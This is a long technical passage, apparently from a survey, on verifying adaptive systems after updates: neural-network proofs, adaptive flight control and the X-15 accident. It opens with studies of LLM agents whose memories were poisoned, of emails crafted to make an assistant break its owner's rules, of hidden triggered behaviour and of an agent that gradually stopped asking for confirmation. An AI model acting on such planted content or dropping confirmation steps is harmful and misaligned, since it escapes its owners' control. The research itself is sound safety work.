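| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Most of the effect comes from what the memories contain, which is how to complete tasks and hardly ever when to decline one. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. In the household tests, the harm appeared early and no model returned to its original level. GPT-4o judged all the answers, so the absolute percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the comparison between columns should be more reliable.

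Retraining can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested language models that train themselves on coding problems they generate. The models' safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

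In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted misleading entries in agents' memories, and a simulated user then praised risky answers and criticised cautious ones. On tasks with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 73.5% of tests in the first round and 94% in the third. These results are poor evidence about ordinary use, because the planted entries were there from the start and most of the failures already occurred in the first round. Without the simulated user's feedback, one model improved slightly over three rounds of questions.

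An agent can also use its memory to become safer. In tests without the simulated user's feedback, Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B safety instructions and a tool for correcting its own memory. Its third-round failure rate on questions was 16.7%, compared with 76.9% when it had neither.

An agent's memory can change in a harmful direction without anyone planting anything in it. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes a 24-round conversation about everyday work in which an agent gradually stopped asking for confirmation. The agent then saved its new habits in a memory file, where they would affect later conversations. No single message caused the harm, so a test that sent each message to a freshly reset agent would probably have found nothing wrong.

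Stored state doesn't always do damage. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) compares 2,000 runs without a certain kind of persistent state with 4,000 runs that had it. The agents' behaviour changed by about 5% on average, but they completed between 74% and 75% of tasks in every condition. Steady task success doesn't rule out a loss of safety, since the agents that Shao and colleagues tested became better at their tasks as they became less safe. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every change in behaviour as a fault.

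These experiments show that a safety test of a model with fixed parameters may provide little evidence about an agent that uses the same model and keeps notes. They don't measure how often commercial agents go wrong, because researchers chose the tasks and memories.

### Updates that developers make

In most of these experiments, nobody approved the new memories before the agent used them. A developer's update, by contrast, happens at a known time and usually gives every customer the same new version. The old test results no longer apply to that version, but the developer can rerun the tests before releasing it. If a thousand customers each have an agent that learns from them, there may soon be a thousand versions that nobody has tested.

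Shao and colleagues add that developers who *fine-tune* a model (train it further on chosen examples) can inspect the examples first. An agent that learns from its own experience gives them much less control over what it learns from.

Developers' own updates can still make a system worse at some tasks. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers had fallen from 84% in March to 51% in June. OpenAI had replaced the model behind the same name, so a customer's tests from March no longer applied, regardless of what the customer had told the model.

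Fine-tuning can also change behaviour in situations very different from the training examples. Shao and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which training on insecure computer code made models misbehave in unrelated areas. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists research on fine-tuned behaviour that remains hidden until a particular context triggers it. Repeating the old tests after an update is therefore necessary, but those tests may not include the context that triggers the behaviour.

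Changing an agent's instructions requires no training. *Safe Personal RSI* tested two risky edits to an assistant's instructions, one encouraging it to act more independently and the other adding pressure to clear the inbox and share requested details. The assistant then received emails designed to make it break its owner's rules. With the model Qwen3-14B, the original instructions led to violations in 21 of 140 runs, the first edit in 39 and the second in 55. Because the researchers made the edits deliberately bad, these numbers show how much harm an edit can do, but not how often an agent would write one itself. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same edits caused at most one violation. A developer who tests new instructions on one model would have to test them again after switching to another.

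## Static verification of a fixed version

Developers who rerun their tests after every update still learn only about the inputs they test. Static verification can cover every input in a stated range, even if there are infinitely many, but the result applies only to the version verified and may not hold after an update.

### Three ways to cover every input

A *model checker* explores every state that a program can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. If it finds one, it lists the steps that led to that state. For the adaptive alarm, those steps could be the readings 95 and then 100. The main limitation is memory use, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the program. Analysts therefore tend to check a simplified model of the program, and Menzies and Pecheur warn that simplifying may remove details that matter to the property. The property can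 then hold in the model but fail in the program.

In *theorem proving*, a person writes a mathematical argument that the program has the property, and software checks every step. The argument can cover infinitely many inputs, as the Cedar developers' proofs about their reference model do. Menzies and Pecheur rank theorem proving as the strongest of the methods they compare and the one that takes the most expertise. When an attempt fails, it usually ends in an unfinished proof, and the person can't tell whether the property is false or they have missed the right argument.

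*Abstract interpretation* runs the program on whole sets of values at once, such as "any number from 0 to 1", and widens each result to a set that is easy to store. The final set contains every value the program can produce, so a correct analysis never misses an error of the kind it looks for. The set may also contain values that never occur, which cause false alarms. PolySpace Verifier, a commercial tool, colours code green if it is free of such errors, red if it is sure to cause one and orange if the analysis is inconclusive. Menzies and Pecheur report that most orange warnings tend to be false alarms, and that there can be so many that real errors are hard to find. More precise analyses raise fewer false alarms but can take far too long.

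Many verification tools for ordinary software now run automatically. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th annual competition between such tools. The competition also evaluates *validators*, which are separate programs that check the evidence behind a verifier's answer.

### A network with two ReLUs

A small neural network shows what such a proof looks like and how an update affects it. A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let

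y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ can each be any number from 0 to 1.

The simplest kind of abstract interpretation is *interval arithmetic*, which keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 2, so the first ReLU is too. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU is between 0 and 1. Therefore y is between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which proves y ≥ −1 for infinitely many inputs with only a few additions.

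In fact y never goes below 0. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two ReLUs separately and allows the first to be 0 while the second is 1. The first is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second is 1 only when x₁ is 1. Splitting the problem into cases keeps track of this:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU is 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.

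The two cases together prove y ≥ 0. The cost is that a network with n ReLUs may need up to 2ⁿ cases.

Now suppose an update changes the network's first weight, the number w that multiplies x₁ inside the first ReLU, from 1 to 0.5. The input (1, 0) then gives y = ReLU(0.5) − ReLU(1) = −0.5. The proof of y ≥ 0 no longer applies, and the property is now false. But y ≥ −1 still holds, as it does for every value of w, because the first ReLU can't be negative and the second, which the update didn't change, can't exceed 1.

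A property may therefore still hold after an update, either because its proof never used the number that changed or because it held with some margin. When w is between 0 and 1, the lowest value of y is w − 1. The property y ≥ −0.1 therefore holds after any update that leaves w at 0.9 or above, while y ≥ 0 fails as soon as w drops below 1. If w falls to 0.9999, y is negative on only 25 inputs in a million, so a thousand random tests would probably miss the failure.

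### Networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table that turned sensor readings into advice, but the table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table and use less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification methods had included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

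*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so splitting on all of them would give 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. The paper's tool instead treats the network as a set of linear equations and lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function. It fixes these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after fixing it five times. Many ReLUs never had to be split.

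One property required the networks never to advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved it for 42 networks in just under eight hours. Proving another property for 41 networks took about four and a half days, and Reluplex timed out on the remaining four. For one network, Reluplex worked on a property for 11 hours before finding an input on which the network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The retrained network would be a new version and need new proofs.

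Katz and colleagues also showed that checking such properties is NP-complete, by translating any instance of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a question about a ReLU network. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst cases, though many practical cases are much easier.

### Current tools and network sizes

Researchers have run a yearly competition for network verifiers since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, up from seven in the previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in both years. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines, which gives tighter limits than intervals because the lines preserve how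 each quantity depends on the inputs. Where the limits are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases and processes many of them at once on a graphics processor.

The ACAS Xu properties are still part of the competition. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per property. On the first 28 in the published results, the French tool PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.1 seconds each. Faster hardware explains some of the improvement, but better methods probably matter more.

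The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of them.

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
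| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Size is not the only source of difficulty. The tool solved every task on the largest network but failed on more than a third of the tasks for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations more complicated than ReLUs. The range of inputs also matters, and some of the tasks on the largest network allowed changes to only a single pixel.

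Most of the image proofs cover small changes to one picture. For the vision transformers, each pixel value could change by at most 1/255 of its full range. Such a proof covers only nearly identical images, though there are an enormous number of them. A few tasks cover a system's whole range of operation, but their networks are small. One set, about safety conditions for simple control systems, uses networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

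Large language models are still far larger than these networks. Qwen3-235B, one of the models in the memory experiments, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition. The sentence classifiers avoid this problem because a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that classifies the list. The proof covers a box of such lists around the known paraphrases of a sentence, but another paraphrase may fall outside the box.

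### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an early prototype, gave 955.

The organisers do not know the correct answers to most of the hard tasks. One set of tasks avoids this problem by encoding 100 logic puzzles with known answers as networks. Another contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary search methods are unlikely to find, and the winner made its only mistake on this set.

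The results for the vision transformers show why such checks are needed. The tool ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties, while the winner reported 123. But the people who set these tasks had removed nearly all the properties with counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have got the same score as ACT. On a different set of 72 tasks, ACT gave seven wrong answers. Its perfect score on the vision transformers may be genuine, but it is only weak evidence that its proofs are correct.

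Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail on the machine. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee Reluplex's results because the tool itself rounds numbers. The 2026 competition ran every claimed counterexample on a fixed software set-up. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the example couldn't be used to refute another tool's proof.

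A better remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. This would also reduce the need to trust whoever wrote the verifier. An AI system wrote the code for Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition, which is encouraging, but the competition is only a finite test.

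### Comparing two networks

If both the reference model and the system under test are neural networks, a verifier can compare them on every input in a range. For a reference f and a system g, the property is

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the range,

where ε is the largest acceptable difference. Researchers call this *equivalence checking*. The verifier feeds the same input to both networks and treats the difference between their outputs as the output of one larger network.

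The two networks can also be successive versions of the same system. When w changes from 1 to 0.5 in the two-ReLU example, the second ReLU is the same in both versions and cancels out. The difference between the outputs is then

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(0.5x₁ + x₂) = 0.5x₁,

which is never more than 0.5. Since the old version satisfied y ≥ 0, the new one must satisfy y ≥ −0.5, and the input (1, 0) shows that this limit is exact. Applying interval arithmetic to each version separately would give a much worse result. It puts the old output between −1 and 2 and the new one between −1 and 1.5, so the two could differ by as much as 3. A good equivalence checker therefore has to follow both versions together.

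A comparison like this carries an old guarantee over to a new version in a weaker form, and the losses can add up over repeated updates. If each of a hundred updates may lower the output by up to 0.01, a guarantee of y ≥ 0 weakens to y ≥ −1.

Combining two networks also doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues combined two copies of one network to prove that similar inputs always give similar outputs, but succeeded only on small networks. The competition's standard format couldn't express properties involving more than one network until a new version was released in 2026. One of that year's new sets of tasks is called "isomorphic ACAS Xu". The name suggests that it compares networks meant to compute the same function, but Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of it. The winner solved all 50 tasks, with 46 proofs and four counterexamples, but each ACAS Xu network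 has only about 13,000 parameters.

### Reusing a proof after an update

After an update, a verifier can reuse the cases from an earlier proof. For the two-ReLU network, these are x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂. If w rises from 1 to 1.5, they give y = 2x₂ + 0.5x₁ and y = 1.5x₁ + x₂ respectively. Neither can be negative, which proves y ≥ 0 for the new version. If w instead falls to 0.5, the case x₁ < x₂ still works, but x₁ ≥ x₂ gives y = 2x₂ − 0.5x₁, which is −0.5 at (1, 0), so the property fails.

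Several tools work roughly like this. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes IVAN, which reuses successful case splits on a related network, and FANC, which carries over the limits computed for one network to approximate copies of it. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang and colleagues use the likelihood of finding a counterexample to direct the search after a network has changed. In the two-ReLU example, the verifier can use the old cases to decide where to look, but it must still check each one with the new weights. Reuse saves time, but a new version has no proof until that check is complete.

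The 2026 paper's own method stores *conflicts*, which are combinations of ReLU cases that can't occur together, and reuses them when the property or the range of inputs changes but the network stays fixed. The paper gives conditions under which this is safe. For example, a combination that never occurs in the full range can't occur in a smaller part of it. A stored conflict can become invalid if the weights change. In the original two-ReLU network, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so a verifier can ignore the case in which the first ReLU receives a negative input. If w falls to −0.5, the input (1, 0) produces that case, and a verifier that kept the old conflict would miss it.

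Methods that can verify a network as it changes would be more useful for adaptive systems. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) cites Wei and Liu's work on verifying networks online while their inputs or weights shift. The time available for each proof depends on how often the weights change.

### A research version of the F-15 controller

NASA researchers found that a controller that learns in flight is hard to verify statically. *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010) examines a model of an adaptive controller for the F-15 aircraft. NASA had flown a prototype based on technology from the same project, but the paper examines a separate research model from 2001, built to help researchers understand neural networks. Its networks compared the output of a conventional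 controller with that of a reference model of the aircraft and learned to correct the difference.

The researchers first ran tests in which they varied 11 parameters, eight in the conventional controller and three that governed the networks' learning. They divided each parameter's range into five parts. Trying every combination would have taken about 49 million runs, so they chose 487 test vectors (sets of parameter values) that together covered every combination of values for any three parameters. Each run simulated ten seconds of flight in steps of 0.005 seconds. Slightly over half of the runs ended in "not a number" values, which a computer returns when a calculation has no meaningful result.

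A program that looked for patterns in the failures found that a high setting of one roll-control parameter almost guaranteed a failure. But failures were also common at other settings, so this pattern didn't explain the cause.

The researchers then gave the whole system to a model checker, which ran out of memory on its first pass through the simulation loop, while the networks were still adjusting. After they removed the neural networks, the same 487 test vectors produced no invalid numbers, and the model checker completed several passes before running out of memory again.

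These results suggested that the fault was in the network that adjusted the roll commands. The researchers recorded its inputs and outputs during a simulation and found a moment when valid inputs produced an invalid output. They then ran the model checker on this network alone, which was small enough to analyse, using those inputs. The model checker traced the fault to a number that the code passed to an exponential function without checking its size. In double-precision arithmetic, e^x overflows to infinity once x exceeds about 709, and further calculations with infinity can give invalid numbers. When the researchers limited the size of the number, the failures disappeared.

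The tests found the fault here, and the model checker traced one recorded failure back to its cause. This is very useful for a repair, but it didn't prove that the repaired controller was free of other faults. A proof about the roll network alone would need to assume a range for its inputs, and someone would have to show that the rest of the system kept them in that range.

### What a proof depends on

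A verifier can only prove a property that someone has written down, and that person may get it wrong. One of the ACAS Xu properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found that 35 networks violated this property. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn. Thompson and colleagues had no requirements document for the F-15 model. They could look for invalid numbers and implausibly fast rolls, which would be wrong in almost any controller, but they couldn't check whether the model did what its designers had intended.

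The proof also applies only to the model that the verifier analyses. Thompson and colleagues therefore ran their model checker on the generated C++ code instead of the design diagrams. The physical world is harder to include. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition concerns the stability of a small drone. To make the problem easier for the verifiers, the task designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The winner proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. The 68 proofs apply to the approximation, and to a real drone only if the approximation is good enough.

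Even with the right property and an accurate model, a proof about a fixed version may not hold after the system changes. Menzies and Pecheur warn that adaptation may make any earlier certification obsolete. How much this matters depends on how often the system changes. A company that releases a new small network every week has plenty of time to prove its properties again. If a controller changed its weights at every 0.005-second step, as in the F-15 simulation, a proof that took two seconds would be 400 versions out of date when it finished. A proof for such a controller would have to cover every version that the adaptation rule can produce, as the proof of y ≥ −1 does for every value of w.

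## Proving limits on the adaptation rule

An adaptation rule can produce too many versions to verify one at a time, but the rule itself stays fixed. An analyst can therefore look for an invariant, a property that the rule preserves on every input. If the initial version has this property, then by induction every later version does too.

### An alarm with a cap

Suppose the designer of the adaptive alarm stops its threshold from rising above 105. The threshold then always stays between 100 and 105:

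1. It starts at 100.
2. The rule only adds 1 or does nothing, so the threshold never falls.
3. The rule adds 1 only when the threshold is below 105, so the threshold never passes 105.

Readings of 105 or more therefore always trigger the alarm, and readings of 99 or less never do. The alarm can differ from the reference only at readings from 100 to 104. In the slow climb from 99 to 200, the capped alarm misses five readings instead of 101. A tester who can set the threshold directly can also confirm this range with 1,206 tests, by trying all 201 readings at each of the six thresholds.

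The cap limits how much the alarm can adapt, but it doesn't make 104 a safe level. If the tank sits at 104 for a week, the alarm may stay silent the whole time, so someone who knows the tank has to decide whether that is acceptable.

The proof depends on the exact rule. Suppose the code stops raising the threshold when it *equals* 105, and a programmer later changes the step from 1 to 2. The threshold then goes from 104 to 106 and keeps rising. The proof also assumes that nothing else, such as a maintenance menu, writes to the threshold.

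### A controller that learns its own gain

In *model reference adaptive control*, a controller adjusts itself so that a physical system, which engineers call the *plant*, behaves like a chosen model. Let x be the plant's state, u the control input, and x' the rate at which x changes. The simplest case is

x' = ax + u,

where a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, x grows by itself unless the controller acts. The desired behaviour comes from a reference model with state xm and command r:

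xm' = −am·xm + r, with am > 0.

The controller applies u = −kx + r, where k is an adjustable gain. If it knew a, it could choose the ideal gain k* = a + am, and the plant would then obey the same equation as the reference model. Since it doesn't know a, it measures the error e = x − xm and changes the gain at the rate

k' = γex,

where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation.

The proof looks for a quantity that can never grow. Subtracting the reference model's equation from the plant's gives

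e' = −am·e − (k − k*)x.

Now define

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ),

which is zero when both the error and the gain are ideal and positive otherwise. Its rate of change is

V' = e·e' + (k − k*)·k'/γ = −am·e² − (k − k*)ex + (k − k*)ex = −am·e².

The update rule makes the two terms with the unknown k* cancel. The remainder is never positive, so V never increases. Engineers call V a *Lyapunov function*, and the invariant is that V never exceeds its starting value.

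V stays bounded, so e and k do too. If the command r is bounded, then xm is bounded, and so is x = e + xm. The total of am·e² over all time can't exceed the starting value of V, and e can't change arbitrarily fast, so e must tend to zero.

The gain k need not tend to k*, however. Let a = 1, am = 3 and γ = 1, so the ideal gain k* is 4. Suppose x = 1, k = 0 and xm = 0 at the start, and r stays at zero. The equations then keep x² + (k − 1)² equal to 2, so x rises to about 1.41 before it falls to zero. With no error left to drive adaptation, k stops at about 2.41. A later command may produce a new error because the gain is wrong, and the controller will then start adapting again.

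The proof also doesn't show that each version would be safe by itself. If this controller were frozen at k = 0, x would grow without limit. The adaptive controller passes through that version safely because the gain keeps rising.

The reference model here is part of the system under test. It drives the adaptation and is not a test oracle for judging whether the controller is correct. A large error just after start-up may be normal. Even when the error is small, it may not show that the controller is correct, because the controller would follow a badly chosen reference model just as closely.

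### Rohrs's counterexamples

The derivation assumes that x' = ax + u describes the plant completely and that the sensor measures x exactly. Real plants also have fast internal dynamics that the designer leaves out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens to such controllers when these assumptions fail. Their main example was the plant

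y' = −y + 2v, with v'' + 30v' + 229v = 229u.

The controller's designer assumes that v equals u, which is nearly true for slow signals. The reference model is ym' = −3ym + 3r. The controller applies u = ky·y + kr·r and adapts both gains, starting from ky = −0.65 and kr = 1.14.

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
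| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Output settles for a long time with an error, then becomes unstable |

In one of the two mechanisms Rohrs and colleagues identified, the plant responds half a cycle late at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second. A correction therefore arrives with the wrong sign and strengthens the oscillation it should reduce, while adaptation keeps increasing the correction's effect. This can't happen in the designer's simplified model, where the delay never exceeds a quarter of a cycle. When the simulated system became unstable, its gains were still well inside the range that linear analysis predicts is stable, so checking stability separately at each fixed set of gains would have missed the problem.

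The other mechanism is a slow drift, seen most easily in the last row of the table. With r = 0, the reference model's output is zero, so the error equals the measured output. The update to ky is then minus the square of that output, so ky can only move further from zero. The simplified model is stable for any negative ky, but a standard stability calculation that includes the fast dynamics shows that the loop becomes unstable once ky falls below about −17.

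The same drift can occur with a constant command of 2. The output matches the command whenever kr = 0.5 − ky, so a steady output doesn't determine which of these pairs of gains the controller should use. A disturbance can push the gains along that line while the output looks normal, so a test that ends before the system becomes unstable will record the controller as settled. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time.

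Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". They acknowledged that part of their argument was heuristic, and the disturbances in their simulations never stopped. A command with enough variation at low enough frequencies can also hold the gains in place. Still, the stability proofs had left out fast dynamics and disturbances, which every physical system has.

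### Repairs and what they cost

Engineers have several standard ways to stop the drift:

| Repair | How it changes the rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Stops adapting when the error is small | Small errors remain |
| Leakage | Constantly pulls the gains towards a preset value | The error may not reach zero, even without a disturbance |
| Projection | Keeps the gains within fixed limits | The controller can't adapt to a plant that needs gains outside them |
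| Probing signals | Add variation to the command | The plant has to keep moving |

Leakage can leave a lasting error. With leakage, the rule in the earlier example becomes k' = γ(ex − σk), where σ is a small positive number. As x approaches zero, the leak lowers k until the plant starts to become unstable again. With a = 1 and r = 0, the system eventually settles at k = 1 and x = √σ or −√σ. If σ is 0.01, an error of magnitude 0.1 remains, which the original rule would have removed.

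Projection preserves the proof for the simplified plant if the ideal gain lies within the limits. Suppose k reaches its upper limit K and the update would push it higher. Holding k at K leaves

V' = −am·e² − (K − k*)ex.

Here ex is positive, so the extra term helps if K is at least k*. If the plant needs a larger gain than the designer allowed, the extra term has the wrong sign and the proof fails. This could happen when an aircraft is damaged, which is one of the main reasons for making a flight controller adaptive.

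Limits on the gains prevent unlimited drift, but they don't by themselves prevent the instability at 16.1 radians per second. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smoother form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants with constant parameters and states the controller can measure. The thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* covers the same class of plants. It notes that practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems had remained an open problem, although the theory dates from the early 1980s.

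Thompson and colleagues observe that analysts who do obtain bounds usually assume the controller is less able to adapt than it is, or use an unrealistically simple model of the aircraft.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15-3, one of three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, whose adaptation rule had no stability proof. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the controller lowered its gains when it detected oscillation at frequencies where instability was likely, and otherwise raised them. This kept the gains as high as possible, and pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, which had fixed gains.

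Major Michael Adams died piloting the aircraft's 65th flight on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor began to disturb the electrical system, and the disturbance lasted almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

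According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended adding a heading display to the control room and screening pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the equipment and on ground control. In their account, the underlying cause was that management hadn't required environmental testing of the experiment. The immediate cause was that the aircraft wasn't designed to warn Adams of the control problems and false data, and ground control didn't warn him either. They list the MH-96 as a contributing factor because it had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and its design let a failure interfere with the pilot's control. They conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented it by switching the controller off.

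Dydek and colleagues give the controller a larger role. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The MH-96 failed to recover, but a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof completed the manoeuvre. Their claim that the modern controller would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely is too strong, because their reconstruction didn't reproduce every event. For example, the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams did. A stability proof also wouldn't have corrected the false data on his instruments.

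### Automated proofs

For larger controllers, finding a suitable V by hand can be very hard. If the system's equations are polynomials, a computer can search for one using *sum-of-squares programming*. The proof above worked because −am·e² is a negative number times a square, and this method searches for similar forms. For instance, x² − 2xy + 2y² can't be negative because it equals (x − y)² + y².

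In *Approximate Verification of a Class of Adaptive Control Systems*, Prasanth, Chen and colleagues use a related method for variables that stay within known limits. If x is between 0 and 1, then 1 + x − x² is positive because it equals 1 + x(1 − x), and both x and 1 − x are non-negative. The computer uses linear programming to try to write a polynomial as a sum of such products with non-negative coefficients.

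The method treats the plant's state, the estimation errors and the adaptive parameters as one combined state. It then works as follows:

1. Search for a function v that never rises faster than the squared size of the outside inputs (the command and any disturbance).
2. Assume that the total of these squared inputs over the whole run is at most 1. Then v can rise by at most 1 from its starting value.
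3. Collect all the states that satisfy this limit. They include every state the system can reach.
4. Check that they all lie within the permitted range. If some don't, try again with more complicated polynomials.

A successful run proves that a quantity such as the tracking error stays within its limit throughout a stated period, whereas many hand proofs show only that the error eventually vanishes. Prasanth and colleagues stress that the method never certifies a faulty system as correct, though this applies only to the mathematical model. The method may never finish, because the states it collects can include some that the system never reaches.

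The number of products is a serious obstacle. A plant with two states, one command and one disturbance leads to ten variables with 20 limits. These limits give 10,626 possible products of degree four or less and about 3.1 million of degree eight or less. Prasanth and colleagues found no useful bound on how many a proof would need.

The premise most likely to fail is the description of the plant and its disturbances. In the proof, the plant has no hidden fast dynamics and the inputs have a limited total. A vibration of 0.5 sin 8t, like the one in Rohrs's simulations, reaches that limit after eight seconds.

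### Keeping learned parameters in a verified set

Projection also works for a neural network if someone can prove a property for a whole set of parameter values. With its other parameters fixed, the two-ReLU network from the discussion of static verification satisfies y ≥ −0.1 whenever its first weight, w, is at least 0.9. The adaptation rule can therefore apply any update to w, then reset w to 0.9 if the result is lower. Every version of the network will then satisfy the bound, even if the training data are wrong or malicious.

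Separate limits may not be enough if two weights can change. Let z be the weight on x₁ in the second ReLU, and suppose w and z both stay between 0.9 and 1.1. With w = 0.9 and z = 1.1, the input (1, 0) gives y = −0.2. Within this range, the verified set has to be the weights that satisfy w ≥ z − 0.1. An update to w = 0.8 and z = 1.1 falls outside that set, and the nearest permitted point is w = 0.9 and z = 1.

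The guarantee covers every input in the stated range, but only if the projected weights are the only part of the system that changes. It no longer applies if the system also learns a new way to prepare its inputs or uses a memory. For a large language model, even obtaining the guarantee is difficult, because nobody knows how to describe a useful verified set over billions of parameters.

### Updates that have to pass a test

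When a proof isn't possible, a system can require statistical evidence before it accepts an update. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed algorithms that do this in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019). Such an algorithm uses part of its data to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. It accepts the candidate only if the test shows, with a chosen confidence, that undesirable behaviour stays below a limit. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution.

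Like the company with weekly releases, a system that updates repeatedly has to divide up its permitted chance of error, but here the number of updates may have no limit. Suppose it should have at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a version with a failure rate above one in 1,000. It can give candidate number i a share of

0.05 × 6/(π²i²),

because these shares add up to 5% even over infinitely many candidates. If a candidate must pass every test, the first needs about 3,500 tests, the tenth 8,100 and the hundredth 12,700. The requirement grows slowly, but each candidate needs fresh tests.

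The weakest premise is usually that the test data resemble future use. An update may change that use. For example, a customer-service agent that becomes more generous with refunds will probably attract more refund requests, so the old test requests will no longer be representative. The guarantee also no longer holds if the accepted version keeps learning before its next test.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

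Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected score. The guarantee of improvement therefore depends on the axioms that describe the machine's hardware, surroundings and score. Nobody has such axioms for an agent that browses the web or answers email, and even with them, the proofs would be extremely hard to find.

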